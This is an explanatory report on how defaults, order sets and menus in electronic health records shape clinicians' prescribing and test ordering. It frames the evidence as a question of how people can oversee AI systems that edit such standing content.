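# Oversight of AI systems that set the defaults humans choose from

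## What does it mean for an AI system to set a default?

Until March 1, 2018, the emergency department at a trauma center in Memphis, Tennessee, used an electronic prescription form that filled in 20 as the number of tablets for oxycodone/acetaminophen, the opioid the department prescribed most. A doctor could type a different number or leave the 20 and sign. According to *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026), the 20 was originally meant to speed up prescribing. In the last four months before the hospital emptied the field, its prescribers signed 1,314 prescriptions for the drug.

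The 20 is a default, an option that already appears in the form or takes effect unless the person changes it. Hospital staff have long set defaults by hand. AI systems now draft, review and edit them too, along with the lists and checklists around them. An AI system that changes one default can influence many decisions without making any of them. How people should check this influence and who should answer for it are questions of AI governance, and most of the evidence on them comes from medicine.

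### Defaults and the forms around them

Defaults come in a weaker and a stronger form. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) describes the weaker form, a configuration setting that fills in certain fields of a new order. The prescriber can change these fields at will, and the order takes effect only when someone signs it. The stronger form takes effect without a signature. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* (Raban, Gates and colleagues, 2023) reviews a study from a neonatal intensive care unit where antibiotic orders began to stop automatically after 48 hours unless a clinician stepped in.

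An empty field is also a setting. At Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx, where Bachhuber and colleagues ran their trial, the number of tablets had typically been either set to 30 or left blank, depending on the product. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012) point out in *Choice Architecture* that any system of choices must have some rule for what happens when the person does nothing. The main way to avoid relying on such a rule is what they call required choice, where the person must pick something before the form will go forward. Memphis moved to required choice in 2018. People faced with a complicated decision often find required choice a nuisance and would rather have a good default.

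Choice architecture is the wider term. It means the way options are presented to the person choosing: which ones appear, in what order and wording, and what is preselected. Thaler and colleagues call anyone who indirectly influences other people's choices a choice architect, and most choice architects do not realize that they are one. One of their examples is a restaurant menu. The chef decides what food there will be, but somebody else decides whether the pasta gets its own heading and which dishes appear in bold. That person may want to sell whatever is about to spoil.

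In a hospital, the options clinicians choose from are mostly presented by software. Clinicians use an electronic health record (EHR) to read patient records, write notes and place orders. Much of the EHR's choice architecture consists of a few kinds of prepared material. An order set is a group of orders for one condition or situation, such as admission for asthma, and some of the orders may be preselected. A template is an outline for a note, with headings and stock phrases already in place. A checklist is a list of steps to carry out or confirm.

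All of these belong to clinical decision support (CDS), the EHR functions that guide decisions. *The Basics*, a page on the US government's health IT website, lists order sets and documentation templates as CDS, along with the better-known alerts and reminders. The *CDS Intervention Typology* on the same site includes checklists under "smart documentation forms". Another government page, *Clinical decision support (CDS) alerts*, calls alerts and rules active support, and order sets and templates passive. "Passive" is a little misleading because an order set still guides decisions. Clinicians may not notice that there is something to disagree with, as they would when an alert interrupts them, because the order set is simply how they place orders.

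### Where the study of defaults came from

Economists came to study defaults largely through pensions. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) studied a large US company that in April 1998 began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan unless they declined. Of these employees, 86% participated, compared with 37% of the previous year's hires at a similar length of service. About three quarters of the participants stayed at the 3% contribution rate the company had chosen. Organ donation became the other standard case, because some countries count every adult who has not opted out as a donor. Thaler and Sunstein's book *Nudge* (2008) turned such findings into a policy program.

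Later studies found smaller benefits from both retirement-saving and organ-donation defaults. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed savers at nine firms and estimated the long-run gain from automatic enrollment at only 0.6% of income. Employees who weren't automatically enrolled caught up on their own, while many who were enrolled changed jobs and cashed out. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, studied countries that switched to opt-out donation between 2000 and 2023. The number of deceased donors rose by 7%, an increase that could be due to chance, and the number of living donors fell by 29%.

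A default can have a much stronger effect on what is entered on a form than on what happens afterwards. This difference is smaller for a prescription than for a pension because the pharmacy dispenses the quantity on the form, though a patient who runs short can come back for more.

### Three ways to affect one prescription

An AI system could affect the Memphis prescription in three ways. It could act, choosing the drug and the number and sending the order with no clinician involved. It could help with one case, by advising the doctor or by writing a draft order, which is prepared for one patient and waits for a clinician's signature. Or it could change the 20 in the settings to another number. The setting is an example of standing content, which applies to every later case until someone changes it. Standing content includes defaults, order sets, templates, checklists and alert rules.

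The same product might do all of this in a day, and the screen does not always show which it is doing. A draft differs from an edit to standing content in whether the change outlasts the case. If a model reads a patient's chart and fills in 12 tablets for that patient, it has written a draft, even if the 12 looks exactly like a default. If the model writes a rule that fills in 12 for every sprained ankle, it has edited standing content.

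An edit to standing content leaves the human formally in charge. Raban and colleagues use Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge: a feature of the choice architecture that alters behavior in a predictable way while forbidding nothing and leaving economic incentives much as they were. Changing the 20 fits this well. Every quantity the doctor could prescribe yesterday is still there today, and each order still gets its own sign-off, meaning a person's approval of a single decision or draft before it takes effect. Nor is the control a fiction. With the 20 in place, at least a quarter of the Memphis prescriptions were for 12 tablets or fewer, so plenty of prescribers did type over it. (The average prescription still shrank by almost three tablets once the field was empty, in a before-and-after comparison at one hospital that cannot rule out other causes.)

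A doctor who signs an order takes the form as given and decides only whether the order suits this patient. The natural time to ask whether 20 is a sensible default for every prescriber and every patient who needs the drug is during change review, when an edit to standing content is examined before release. A physician halfway through a night shift is in no position to do that review and hasn't been asked to.

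*Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design proposal for AI in virtual and augmented reality, makes nearly the same distinctions. Its "Agentic Worker" carries out delegated tasks that a person approves, and its "Advisor" sets out alternatives and trade-offs. Its "Choice Architect" shapes the context in which a person chooses, for instance by highlighting rest weeks in a calendar and asking for confirmation before the user overrides a rest day. The proposal would protect users by keeping the AI's intent visible and preserving their right to contest and override. That seems right for a calendar, which has one owner who can see the highlighting and turn it off. A hospital default is a harder case because it reaches hundreds of clinicians who had no part in choosing it, and the patients whose treatment it affects will mostly not know it exists.

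### What an edit can change

The number in a field is the simplest thing to edit, but there are many others. Raban and colleagues sort hospital interventions with a taxonomy by Münscher, Vetter and Scheuerle, which has nine techniques in three groups. "Decision information" covers presenting facts to the chooser by translating them, making them visible or adding a social comparison. "Decision structure" covers changing the options themselves, through defaults, effort, the range of options and their consequences. "Decision assistance" covers reminders and help with commitments. The 24 interventions in the review use five of the nine techniques, most often changes to defaults.

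The table lists six things an edit can change. The checklist example is invented, because the review excludes studies that introduced checklists. The other examples come from hospitals in the review.

| What the edit changes | Technique, as Raban and colleagues classify it | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| The preselected value | Change choice defaults | In the order set for use after a platelet transfusion, the follow-up platelet count goes from optional to preselected |
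| Which options appear | Change range or composition of options | The order set for use after a caesarean loses its combination opioids and gains non-opioid painkillers |
| Their order | Provide reminders, by making information more or less salient | Lactated Ringer's solution moves above normal saline in the list of intravenous fluids |
| Their wording | Make information visible | Urine tests on a quick-order list gain labels: one for patients with symptoms of infection, one for patients without |
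| The effort an option takes | Change option-related effort | The recurring order for daily laboratory tests disappears, and clinicians must order each day's tests by hand |
| What a checklist leaves out | Not covered | A checklist for use before surgery loses its line on blood thinners |

These categories overlap. One hospital removed hydroxyethyl starch, an intravenous fluid, from its admission order set, and the review classifies this as a change in effort. Another removed a daily laboratory test from an order set, and the review classifies that as a change in the range of options. Both edits hid an item and made it slower to order. The urine-test edit also changed more than the wording, since it replaced a plain urine culture with a test that leads to a culture.

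This looseness dates from the taxonomy's creation. Its three creators sorted 127 tested interventions until new cases no longer required new categories, as Vetter explains in *Possibilities, boundaries, and consequences of choice architecture*, a dissertation that reprints the work. Four other people then sorted 55 of the cases independently, and all four agreed on 47% of them. So a reviewer overseeing an AI system should not expect each edit to fit clearly into one category. An edit meant to "tidy up" an order set may change which options appear, their order, and how many clicks it takes to reach the rest.

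Edits also differ in whether they work. Clinicians ordered less Ringer's solution after it moved to the top of the list, which the investigators attributed to a change in the patients. Position on a list may well matter less in a hospital than in a school cafeteria, where Thaler and colleagues imagine children eating whatever comes first. The studies of preselected values have more consistent results.

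A clinician who sees a wrong number can correct it, but if a checklist omits an item, they have to remember it without the prompt the checklist was meant to provide. It is hard to say how often such omissions do harm, because the evidence on checklists is mixed. Raban and colleagues note that surgical checklists had early successes, but that results conflicted as more hospitals adopted them.

The interventions in the review were also simple. Raban and colleagues excluded studies of predictive algorithms and other machine learning because they wanted changes that hospital staff could make with the systems they already had. This exclusion probably matters little for a default's effect on clinicians, since the form looks the same whoever edited it. It might matter somewhat if clinicians knew an AI system had set the default. Raban and colleagues attribute part of a default's influence to the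 belief that its designers had good reasons, and people may be more or less willing to extend that belief to an AI system than to a hospital committee.

The larger difference is in who designs the form. Raban and colleagues observe that a default in an electronic health record shifts the burden of deciding what care is appropriate onto the system's designer. When the designer is a pharmacist or a committee of physicians, at least someone made that decision and can give reasons for it. An AI system can now do the designer's work, but the usual human check is still the clinician's signature at the end of each case. How should people oversee a system that influences decisions by setting the default rather than by making the final choice?

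## How far do defaults in health records change prescribing and test ordering?

The more a default changes people's decisions, the more closely they need to watch it. Hospitals are a good place to measure this effect because electronic health records log every order. Hospitals also sometimes change a default setting and later change it back, which gives researchers something close to an experiment.

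### Orders that arrive already ticked

In 2012, the Penn State Hershey Medical Center, a teaching hospital with about 550 beds, changed a default in its order set for platelet transfusions and then changed it back. The order set included a follow-up platelet count, a blood test that helps show whether the transfusion worked. When the test was not preselected, clinicians ticked it in 7% of their transfusion orders. After the hospital preselected it, the share of orders that included the test rose to 59.4%. About three months later the hospital stopped preselecting the test, and the share fell to 7.5%.

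In *Default settings of computerized physician order entry system order sets*, Olson, Hollenbeak and colleagues (2015) analyzed 3,285 platelet transfusion orders from that year. Testing rose, then fell back to its old level once the default setting changed. A general drift toward more testing could explain the rise but not the fall. Doctors had no guideline on whether the test was necessary, and the hospital gave them no new advice during this period.

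The percentages are shares of transfusion orders, and one patient may need many transfusions. The researchers counted a test only if the clinician ordered it within five minutes of the transfusion. If some doctors used to order the count an hour later, or relied on the next morning's routine blood test, the total number of tests rose by less than the figures suggest.

About half of all orders included the test only because it was preselected, and clinicians did not keep selecting it themselves once the hospital stopped preselecting it. Olson and colleagues think the results support the idea that clinicians follow order sets with little thought. That goes a bit far, since two in five orders omitted the test even when it was preselected.

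The hospital reversed the change because clinicians objected, fearing that the extra blood draws, taken through catheters in large veins, would cause infections, especially in cancer patients. Nobody had considered this risk beforehand. In the same review of order sets, the hospital had also preselected a follow-up test after red cell transfusions. That test rose from 8.3% of orders to 57.5%, and the hospital kept the default.

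Removing a preselected option can matter as much as adding one. In one study that Raban and colleagues reviewed, a hospital stopped preselecting telemetry (continuous heart rhythm monitoring) in one of its order sets, and the share of patients with an order for it fell from 79.1% to 21.3%. Telemetry use did not change significantly among patients admitted through two other order sets that the hospital left unchanged. The investigators couldn't determine whether patients were better or worse off.

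A default can add less when clinicians would have ordered the item for most patients anyway. Another hospital in the review preselected several orders for asthma admissions. Orders for a breathing test rose from 18.8% of patients to 55.9%, while orders to weigh the patient rose only from 79.2% to 94.8%.

*The effect of defaults in an electronic health record* (Probst, Shaffer and Chan, 2013) compared three versions of a laboratory test list for children in the hospital: one with nothing preselected, one with everything preselected, and one with only recommended tests preselected. According to CLP Magazine's *To Trim Fat, Trim the Menu*, preselecting everything raised testing costs by $71 per patient. Clinicians also ordered more tests with the recommended set than with the empty list. Shaffer pointed out that a recommended set keeps costs down, but people must first agree on which tests belong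 in it.

### What a menu leaves out

Doctors in intensive care at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England meant to use less intravenous starch, but they kept giving it. In April 2009 the unit deleted starch from its template for prescribing fluids, though doctors could still prescribe it elsewhere in the system. Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues (2013), in *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool*, report that the average volume of starch per patient fell from 480 ml to 21 ml. Raban and colleagues include a later paper on what appears to be the same edit, in which the share of patients given starch fell from 54.1% to 3.1% and stayed low for 42 months. The unit had no comparison group, so some of the fall might have happened anyway because doctors already wanted to cut back.

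A randomized trial in Portugal gives stronger evidence on menus. Family doctors in Porto used software with a "basic" menu of twelve tests, and could order all twelve by double-clicking the menu's title. In *The effect of a test ordering software intervention*, Martins, Teixeira and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned nine computer servers, used by a total of 117 doctors, to keep this menu or receive a new one. The new menu dropped five tests, including uric acid and chest X-rays, mainly because they were not recommended for routine screening. It added five others, including mammography and a stool test for hidden blood. Doctors could still order a dropped test by typing its name.

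Over the next eight months, doctors with the new menu ordered 14.0 of the dropped tests per 100 consultations, compared with 29.3 for doctors with the old one. Among the added tests, only orders for the stool test rose significantly, from 4.9 to 6.3 per 100 consultations. One possible reason is that doctors stopped ordering the whole menu with one click, because few patients need every test in a bundle that includes a mammogram and a Pap smear.

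The new software also put colored dots beside some tests to show what a US expert panel recommended, so the menu was not the only difference. But the dots probably had little effect. Three of the five dropped tests had no dot, and their use fell by more than half. Resting electrocardiograms, which had a red dot meaning "not recommended", fell only from 6.4 to 5.4 per 100 consultations, a drop that could be due to chance. Only nine servers were randomized, but chance is unlikely to explain an effect as large as the overall one.

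Adding an option without preselecting it has had mixed results elsewhere too. One hospital in the Raban review added regular doses of acetaminophen to an order set that had offered the drug only as needed. Orders for regular doses stayed at zero. The hospital also added a second type of stomach-protecting drug, and its use rose from zero to 20% of patients.

A menu can also put an option one step further away. In January 2012 the University of Pennsylvania changed what its internal medicine doctors saw when they searched for a brand-name drug. The screen had listed the brand followed by its generic equivalents. After the change it listed only the generics, and doctors had to open another tab to see the brand. *Using default options within the electronic health record* (2014) compares these doctors with family medicine doctors who kept the old display. Generic prescribing rose by 5.4 percentage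 points more in internal medicine, from a starting rate between roughly 75% and 80%. The difference was 10.5 points for beta-blockers and 4.0 for statins. For proton-pump inhibitors, a group of heartburn drugs, it was too small to distinguish from chance. Wang and Groene (2020), in *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, report the investigators' explanation that patients can buy these drugs without a prescription and may already have a favorite.

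In November 2014, Penn introduced a different design that prescribed the generic unless the doctor ticked a box labeled "dispense as written". *Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (2016) contrasts the two designs and cautions against assuming that every default has the same effect. The checkbox came closer to overruling doctors because it took effect after they had chosen a drug, while hiding the brand names changed what they saw as they chose.

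### A number already in the field

Unlike a tick box, a default quantity can be changed by a little or a lot, and its measured effect varies greatly depending on what researchers count. *EMR Implementation of Default Opioid Prescription Quantities* (Delgado et al., 2018) studied two Penn emergency departments that introduced a default of 10 tablets for a common opioid that previously had no default. The share of prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3%, but the average number of tablets did not change.

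The two results are compatible. A default of 10 may lead a doctor who would have written 20 to prescribe less, and one who would have written 6 to prescribe more. A default therefore reduces the total only if doctors were mostly prescribing more than the default before. A research brief from LDI (2018), a health economics institute at Penn, notes that quantities in these departments were already low.

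American doctors were already cutting back on opioids, which is another problem for studies of opioid defaults. Bachhuber and colleagues randomized 36 clinics and emergency departments in the Bronx to a default of 10 tablets or to their existing settings, and followed 21,331 patients. At the sites with the new default, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1%, but it also rose at the other sites, from 28.4% to 36.0%. After adjustment, the default accounted for a rise of 7.6 percentage points and about two fewer tablets per prescription. A before-and-after study of the changed sites alone would have put the default's effect at 15.8 percentage points, about twice as large.

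*Effect of an Electronic Health Record "Nudge" on Opioid Prescribing* (Ancker, Gossey and colleagues, 2020) used a model to account for the trend. Two New York organizations set a default of 12 tablets, a three-day supply in line with a national guideline. At an academic practice, the share of prescriptions within that limit rose from 12% to 31%. In the model, 11 percentage points of that rise came as an immediate jump when the default was introduced. At a network of community health centers, where 44% of prescriptions already met the guideline, the share did not change significantly.

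Ancker and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect: the community centers had less room to improve. That fits the asthma results, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. The model estimated a rise of 7 points for the community centers, with a margin of error from a fall of 2 to a rise of 17. That range includes the academic practice's 11-point rise. The community centers wrote only about a fifth as many prescriptions, so the default may have worked there too without the study detecting it.

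Montoy and colleagues tested how much the default number of tablets affects prescribing in two California emergency departments. Every four weeks for 20 weeks, they randomly gave each department a default of 5, 10 or 15 tablets, or a blank field, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Before the trial, the average prescription was 14.8 tablets, according to HCPLive. Physician's Weekly reports that clinicians prescribed 0.19 more tablets for each tablet added to the default, so raising the default by 10 would add about two tablets to the average prescription. A lower default was associated with fewer tablets in eight of fifteen comparisons between settings, no difference in six and more tablets in one.

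Defaults seem to have had a larger effect on prescriptions after surgery. *Experiences and Outcomes of Using e-Prescribing for Opioids* (Guilcher, Cimino and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which the median prescription fell from 30 pills to 20 once hospitals lowered the default. Those hospitals also ran a teaching session for physicians, so the default doesn't account for the whole drop. To avoid this problem, Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, cut the default from 30 doses to 12 without announcing it, for adolescents and young adults having their tonsils out. The share of prescriptions for 12 doses or fewer rose by 46 percentage points relative to a comparison group. The patients took about as much opioid medicine as before and had no worse pain, so the main difference was presumably fewer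 leftover pills.

Removing a default altogether gives less consistent results. In Memphis, Lord and colleagues found that emergency doctors cut their prescriptions by about five tablets after the default of 20 was removed, but surgical residents barely changed theirs. The residents may have kept writing 20 out of habit or because it suited their patients. Lord and colleagues favor habit, because senior surgeons treating similar patients did cut back. They also cite two earlier studies in which removing a default had little effect, and suggest this was partly because the default had been lower, at 15.

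### What reaches the patient

All of these studies measured what clinicians ordered, but few tracked patients' outcomes. As with pensions and organ donation, a default can change people's choices much more than the outcomes that follow.

*Electronic health record intervention to increase use of NSAIDs as analgesia* (Bongiovanni, Pletcher and colleagues, 2023) tested a default in the order set for pain relief on admission at three University of California, San Francisco hospital sites. The order set offered non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), such as ibuprofen. The hospitals hoped that using more NSAIDs would reduce opioid use. The trial randomized 1,049 clinicians, who handled 9,595 hospital stays over a year. Half saw an NSAID already ticked, while the others had to pick one or state that the patient should not have one.

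The tick raised NSAID orders from 36% of stays to 43%, and the share of stays in which patients received the drug from 30% to 34%. Opioid use did not change, and pain scores were slightly higher with the tick, though probably not by enough to matter to patients. The same team had earlier tested whether forcing clinicians to choose would increase NSAID orders, but the order rate was 22% with or without the forced choice.

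Preselecting the order also increased NSAID orders for patients with a recorded reason to avoid these drugs, such as kidney disease. Their orders rose from about 18% to about 25%, as large a rise as among patients in general. Clinicians in both groups saw text beneath the order listing the reasons to avoid each drug. Deaths, kidney injuries and stomach bleeds were about equally common in both groups.

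*Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial, in which 11 US hospitals switched, in random order, to automatically requesting a palliative care consultation for older patients with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. Clinicians could cancel the request. Among 24,065 patients who stayed at least three days, the share who received a consultation rose from 16.6% to 43.9%. Length of stay, the main outcome, did not change, and hospital deaths were about as common as before.

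The National Institute on Aging, which funded the trial, notes that clinicians canceled fewer than 10% of the default orders. Yet more than half of the patients never had the consultation. This may be because the trial did not require hospitals to add palliative care staff to carry out the orders.

Besides leading to more meetings, the EHR default made patients more likely to leave the hospital with a do-not-resuscitate order and more likely to go to hospice. For a patient or family, these are about as consequential as medical decisions get, though researchers tend to classify them as "process of care".

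*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar default at 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee. Each week a scoring algorithm identified patients with advanced cancer, and a staff member checked the charts for mistakes. In the clinics randomized to the default, oncologists received a message that a referral would go ahead unless they objected within 48 hours and gave a reason. A nurse then phoned the patient to offer a visit. Palliative care visits rose from 8.3% of patients to 43.9%, coincidentally the same figure as in the hospital trial.

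Patients exercised their choice more often than oncologists did. Oncologists blocked 31 of the 296 referrals and let 265 through. When a nurse called those 265 patients, 166 agreed to a visit and 99 did not take up the offer. In all, 130 patients completed a visit. The phone call was part of the intervention, so these figures don't show how much the default would have done by itself.

Parikh and colleagues found no improvement in quality of life, but only 78 of the 562 patients completed a survey at 24 weeks, so they could easily have missed a real benefit. Among patients who died during the trial, 6.5% in the default group (6 patients) had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1% (14 patients) in the other group. This difference is encouraging, since late treatment often brings burdens without much benefit, but it is based on few patients.

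### How much to trust the numbers

The table gives the main results, with effects on patients in a separate column.

| Study | Design | Edit | Effect on orders or care | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | One hospital, change then reversal | Platelet count preselected | 7% to 59.4% of transfusion orders, then back to 7.5% | No data |
| Herbert and colleagues | One intensive care unit, before and after | Starch removed from template | 480 ml to 21 ml per patient | No data |
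| Martins and colleagues | Nine servers, randomized | Five tests removed from menu | 14.0 against 29.3 per 100 consultations | No data |
| Bachhuber and colleagues | 36 sites, randomized | Default of 10 opioid tablets | 7.6 points more prescriptions for 10 or fewer | No clear change in visits or hospital stays |
| Ancker and colleagues | Two organizations, time series | Default of 12 opioid tablets | Up 11 points at one, no clear change at the other | No data |
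| Chua and colleagues | 237 patients, comparison group | Default cut from 30 opioid doses to 12 | 46 points more prescriptions at the lower level | Pain control unchanged |
| Bongiovanni and colleagues | 1,049 clinicians, randomized | NSAID preselected | 43% against 36% of stays | Opioid use unchanged |
| Courtright and colleagues | 11 hospitals, randomized order | Palliative consultation by default | 43.9% against 16.6% of patients | Length of stay and deaths unchanged |
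| Parikh and colleagues | 15 clinics, randomized | Palliative referral by default | 43.9% against 8.3% of patients | Quality of life unchanged, less late treatment |

Raban and colleagues report that all nine default changes in their review improved care. Such a uniform result warrants some suspicion. Only one of the review's 18 studies had a low risk of bias, and it tested a pharmacist's note explaining a laboratory result, not a default. The only randomized trial tested showing doctors the prices of laboratory tests, which is not a default either, and the total number of tests did not change.

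"Improved" also overstates the results of some of the nine studies. The hospital in the Hershey study withdrew its platelet count default because it was causing too many blood draws, and the Penn opioid default did not change the average prescription. The nine studies show that defaults changed orders in the direction the hospital intended, which is not necessarily an improvement.

Ratings of study quality also vary between reviews. In one study included in both reviews, an emergency department removed several urine tests from its list of frequent orders, and urine cultures fell by 46.6%. Wang and Groene rate the study's quality as strong, but Raban and colleagues, using a different rating tool, judge it to be at serious risk of bias.

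Weak study designs matter most when effects are small. A general decline in opioid prescribing can easily produce a drop of two tablets, but ordinary bias can't plausibly produce a jump from 7% to 59% and back. Randomized studies have also found large effects. The palliative care trials found differences of 27 and 36 percentage points, and the Portuguese menu halved the use of the dropped tests. The NSAID and Bronx trials found smaller differences of around 7 points. No single percentage can therefore describe how much defaults change orders. The effect seems to depend on how far the default is from what clinicians already do, and on whether they already have a firm view about what to order.

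The effects of defaults last, as far as anyone has checked. Three of the default studies in the Raban review ran for a year or more, and the effect held in all of them. In the Bronx it held for the full 18 months. By contrast, when one hospital removed the option of ordering daily blood tests in advance, testing fell by 8.5% but returned to its old level within a year. Perhaps clinicians get used to extra effort or find a way around it, whereas a default applies to every new order. If so, the effect of a badly chosen default will not fade by itself.

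Published studies may overstate how much defaults change ordering, because hospitals can change a default cheaply and without telling anyone, and staff have more reason to write up a change that worked than one that did nothing. Nobody knows how many failures went unreported. The disappointing results that were published mostly come from edits that removed a default, forced a choice or set a number close to existing practice. There are almost no published failures of edits that preselected something clinicians rarely ordered, either because such edits work well or because the failures are seldom published. To find out what its own edit did, a hospital will have to count orders before and after the change, preferably with a comparison group.

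## Why do people keep a default, and how much influence does that give whoever sets it?

Counting orders before and after an edit to a default shows how much the default affected what clinicians ordered, but not why they kept it, which matters for oversight. If clinicians keep a default because changing it is a nuisance, a hospital can reduce a bad default's influence by making it easier to change. That won't help much if they keep it because they trust whoever set it.

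### Three reasons to leave a default alone

People may keep a default because it saves effort, because they take it as advice, or because they judge the other options against it. Psychologists usually give these three reasons, which Dinner, Johnson and colleagues brought together in 2011. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) call them ease, endorsement and endowment in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, and work out what follows from each.

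Changing a default takes clicks, and the person also has to work out what they want instead. If people keep defaults to avoid this effort, they should keep a default more often when it is harder to change. Chile, for example, used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarized statement. This explanation also implies that small errors survive more often than large ones, because they are less worth fixing, and that it makes no difference who set the default.

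If people keep a default because they take it as a recommendation, their opinion of whoever set it matters a great deal. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had designed the choice. We would also expect beginners to follow defaults more than experts do, and anyone who learns that a number was arbitrary to stop following it.

Endowment relies on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Once people think of an option as what they already have, giving it up feels like a loss. In one experiment, researchers made a policy more attractive just by labeling it the status quo. Endowment implies that people are less willing to give up an old default than a new one. Prescribing fewer than the usual 20 tablets on a form may feel like withholding something, even though the doctor doesn't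 own them.

Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters read 58 sets of results and score how strongly each default would trigger endorsement, endowment and ease. Defaults had larger effects where the raters saw more endorsement or more endowment. Ease made no measurable difference, but this is weak evidence that ease doesn't matter, because the raters were judging from descriptions and few of the studies made opting out much harder than the rest.

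Experiments on time pressure suggest that people keep defaults partly to save effort. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which a default helped the desired option more when people had little time to decide. With more time, the advantage was trivial or absent. Hurried people may be saving effort, or they may be relying on the default as the only advice available.

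### What the surgeons said

A Michigan hospital cut the default opioid prescription for tonsillectomy patients from 30 doses to 12 without announcing it. *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* (Chua, Thorne and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews that the lead researcher held a year later with 16 of the 20 eligible surgeons and residents. None of them had noticed the change. Ten had written at least one prescription for 12 doses, and several of them wrongly believed that the new default had not affected what they prescribed.

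Some of the residents may never have seen the old default, because they rotate through the children's service for three months at a time. The senior surgeons didn't have that excuse, and one of them conceded that the edit had changed their prescribing, but "not with my knowledge".

Many of those interviewed described the default as a sign of what was appropriate. One resident said that it makes doctors think this is the right amount for the operation: "We're very hardwired to believe Epic." (Epic makes the hospital's EHR software.) Another resident assumed that people "way smarter than me" had used actual data to create the order set. That was true of the default of 12, which the researchers based on how many doses earlier patients said they took. But the old default of 30 came from the same order set and was far more than most patients needed.

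Others talked about effort. A resident said that anyone using the order set would click the default because they were hurrying from one case to the next: "We're not gonna override things." Another said the surgeons could do 15 tonsillectomies on a busy day.

A senior surgeon agreed that a default can tell doctors what is appropriate, "although not for me", and thought that busy residents relied on order sets more. We would expect this if people keep defaults because they read them as recommendations. But people are poor judges of how much defaults influence them, as the surgeons who denied being influenced had just shown.

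Several of the surgeons wanted to know where a default came from before trusting it. One said it could be from "an IT person in Wisconsin", where Epic has its headquarters, somebody who knew a lot about usage, or a colleague quietly trying to change everyone's practice. An AI system is now another possible source. The surgeon was willing to follow a default that had a reasonable, evidence-based rationale.

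The interviews come from one department, and the interviewer had led the study that changed the default, which may have made people less critical of it. The surgeons were also explaining behavior they had not noticed at the time, so some of what they said was probably guesswork. Their accounts still suggest that endorsement and effort work together, since a resident who is in a hurry and trusts the order set has two reasons to keep the default number.

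### The average effect across fields

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined studies covering 73,675 people and found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68, measured in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. In yes-or-no choices, preselecting an option raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points.

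The 58 individual results varied widely. Of these, 46 were clearly positive, two were clearly negative and ten were too uncertain to classify. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases, worse for environmental choices, and neither notably better nor worse for health decisions.

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) covered more than 440 effects from over 200 publications on nudges of every kind. The average effect was 0.43 after a correction to the published figure. For defaults alone, it was 0.62. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* puts the figure for defaults at 0.58, from only 14 results. These estimates for defaults are close together, but they probably share many of the same studies, so they do not independently confirm each other.

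As with the hospital studies, publication bias (failures going unpublished) could make all of these averages too high. Mertens and colleagues saw signs of this in their own data, where small studies tended to report larger effects. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the data by combining several models of how failures go unpublished, giving most weight to the models that fit best. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) tried three other corrections and got similar results.

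| Analysis | What it averages | Before correction for publication bias | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Defaults | 0.62 | No separate estimate |
| Maier and colleagues | All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Maier and colleagues | Changes to decision structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Szaszi and colleagues | All nudges | 0.43 | −0.01 to 0.08 |

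The reanalysis does not show that defaults fail. Maier and colleagues grouped defaults with other changes to "decision structure" instead of estimating them separately. The corrected estimate for that group was 0.12, with a plausible range of 0.00 to 0.43, and they call the evidence undecided. They also found that effects still varied widely after the correction, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does not.

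Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the near-zero average. The correction behind that average assumes that true effects spread evenly around their mean. Since 91% of the published effects are positive, an average near zero would then require many unpublished studies in which nudges backfired. Those studies may exist, or most nudges may have small positive effects and a few have large ones. The data fit both explanations. The blog's own estimate, using only positive results, is 0.37 after correction. That is a reasonable estimate of the effect when a nudge works, but leaving out the negative results all but guarantees a positive average.

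Szaszi and colleagues name defaults as an exception to their pessimism, but this exception is less secure than it sounds. The only source they cite for it is the analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, which included a check for missing studies. Oddly, the check suggested that the missing studies had found larger effects. Jachimowicz and colleagues urge caution about this result because such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

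Research on food gives some independent evidence that defaults influence choices. Schäufele-Elbers, Bosnjak and colleagues (2025) combined 33 field experiments on reducing meat consumption in places such as canteens and restaurants. According to Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge*, changing the default was the only technique that worked, and it cut meat consumption by 54% on average. Only 12 of the 78 results concerned defaults. ScienceNews.dk's *Small on average* describes an analysis of diets and food waste in which changes to the choice setting, including defaults, still had an effect after correction for publication bias.

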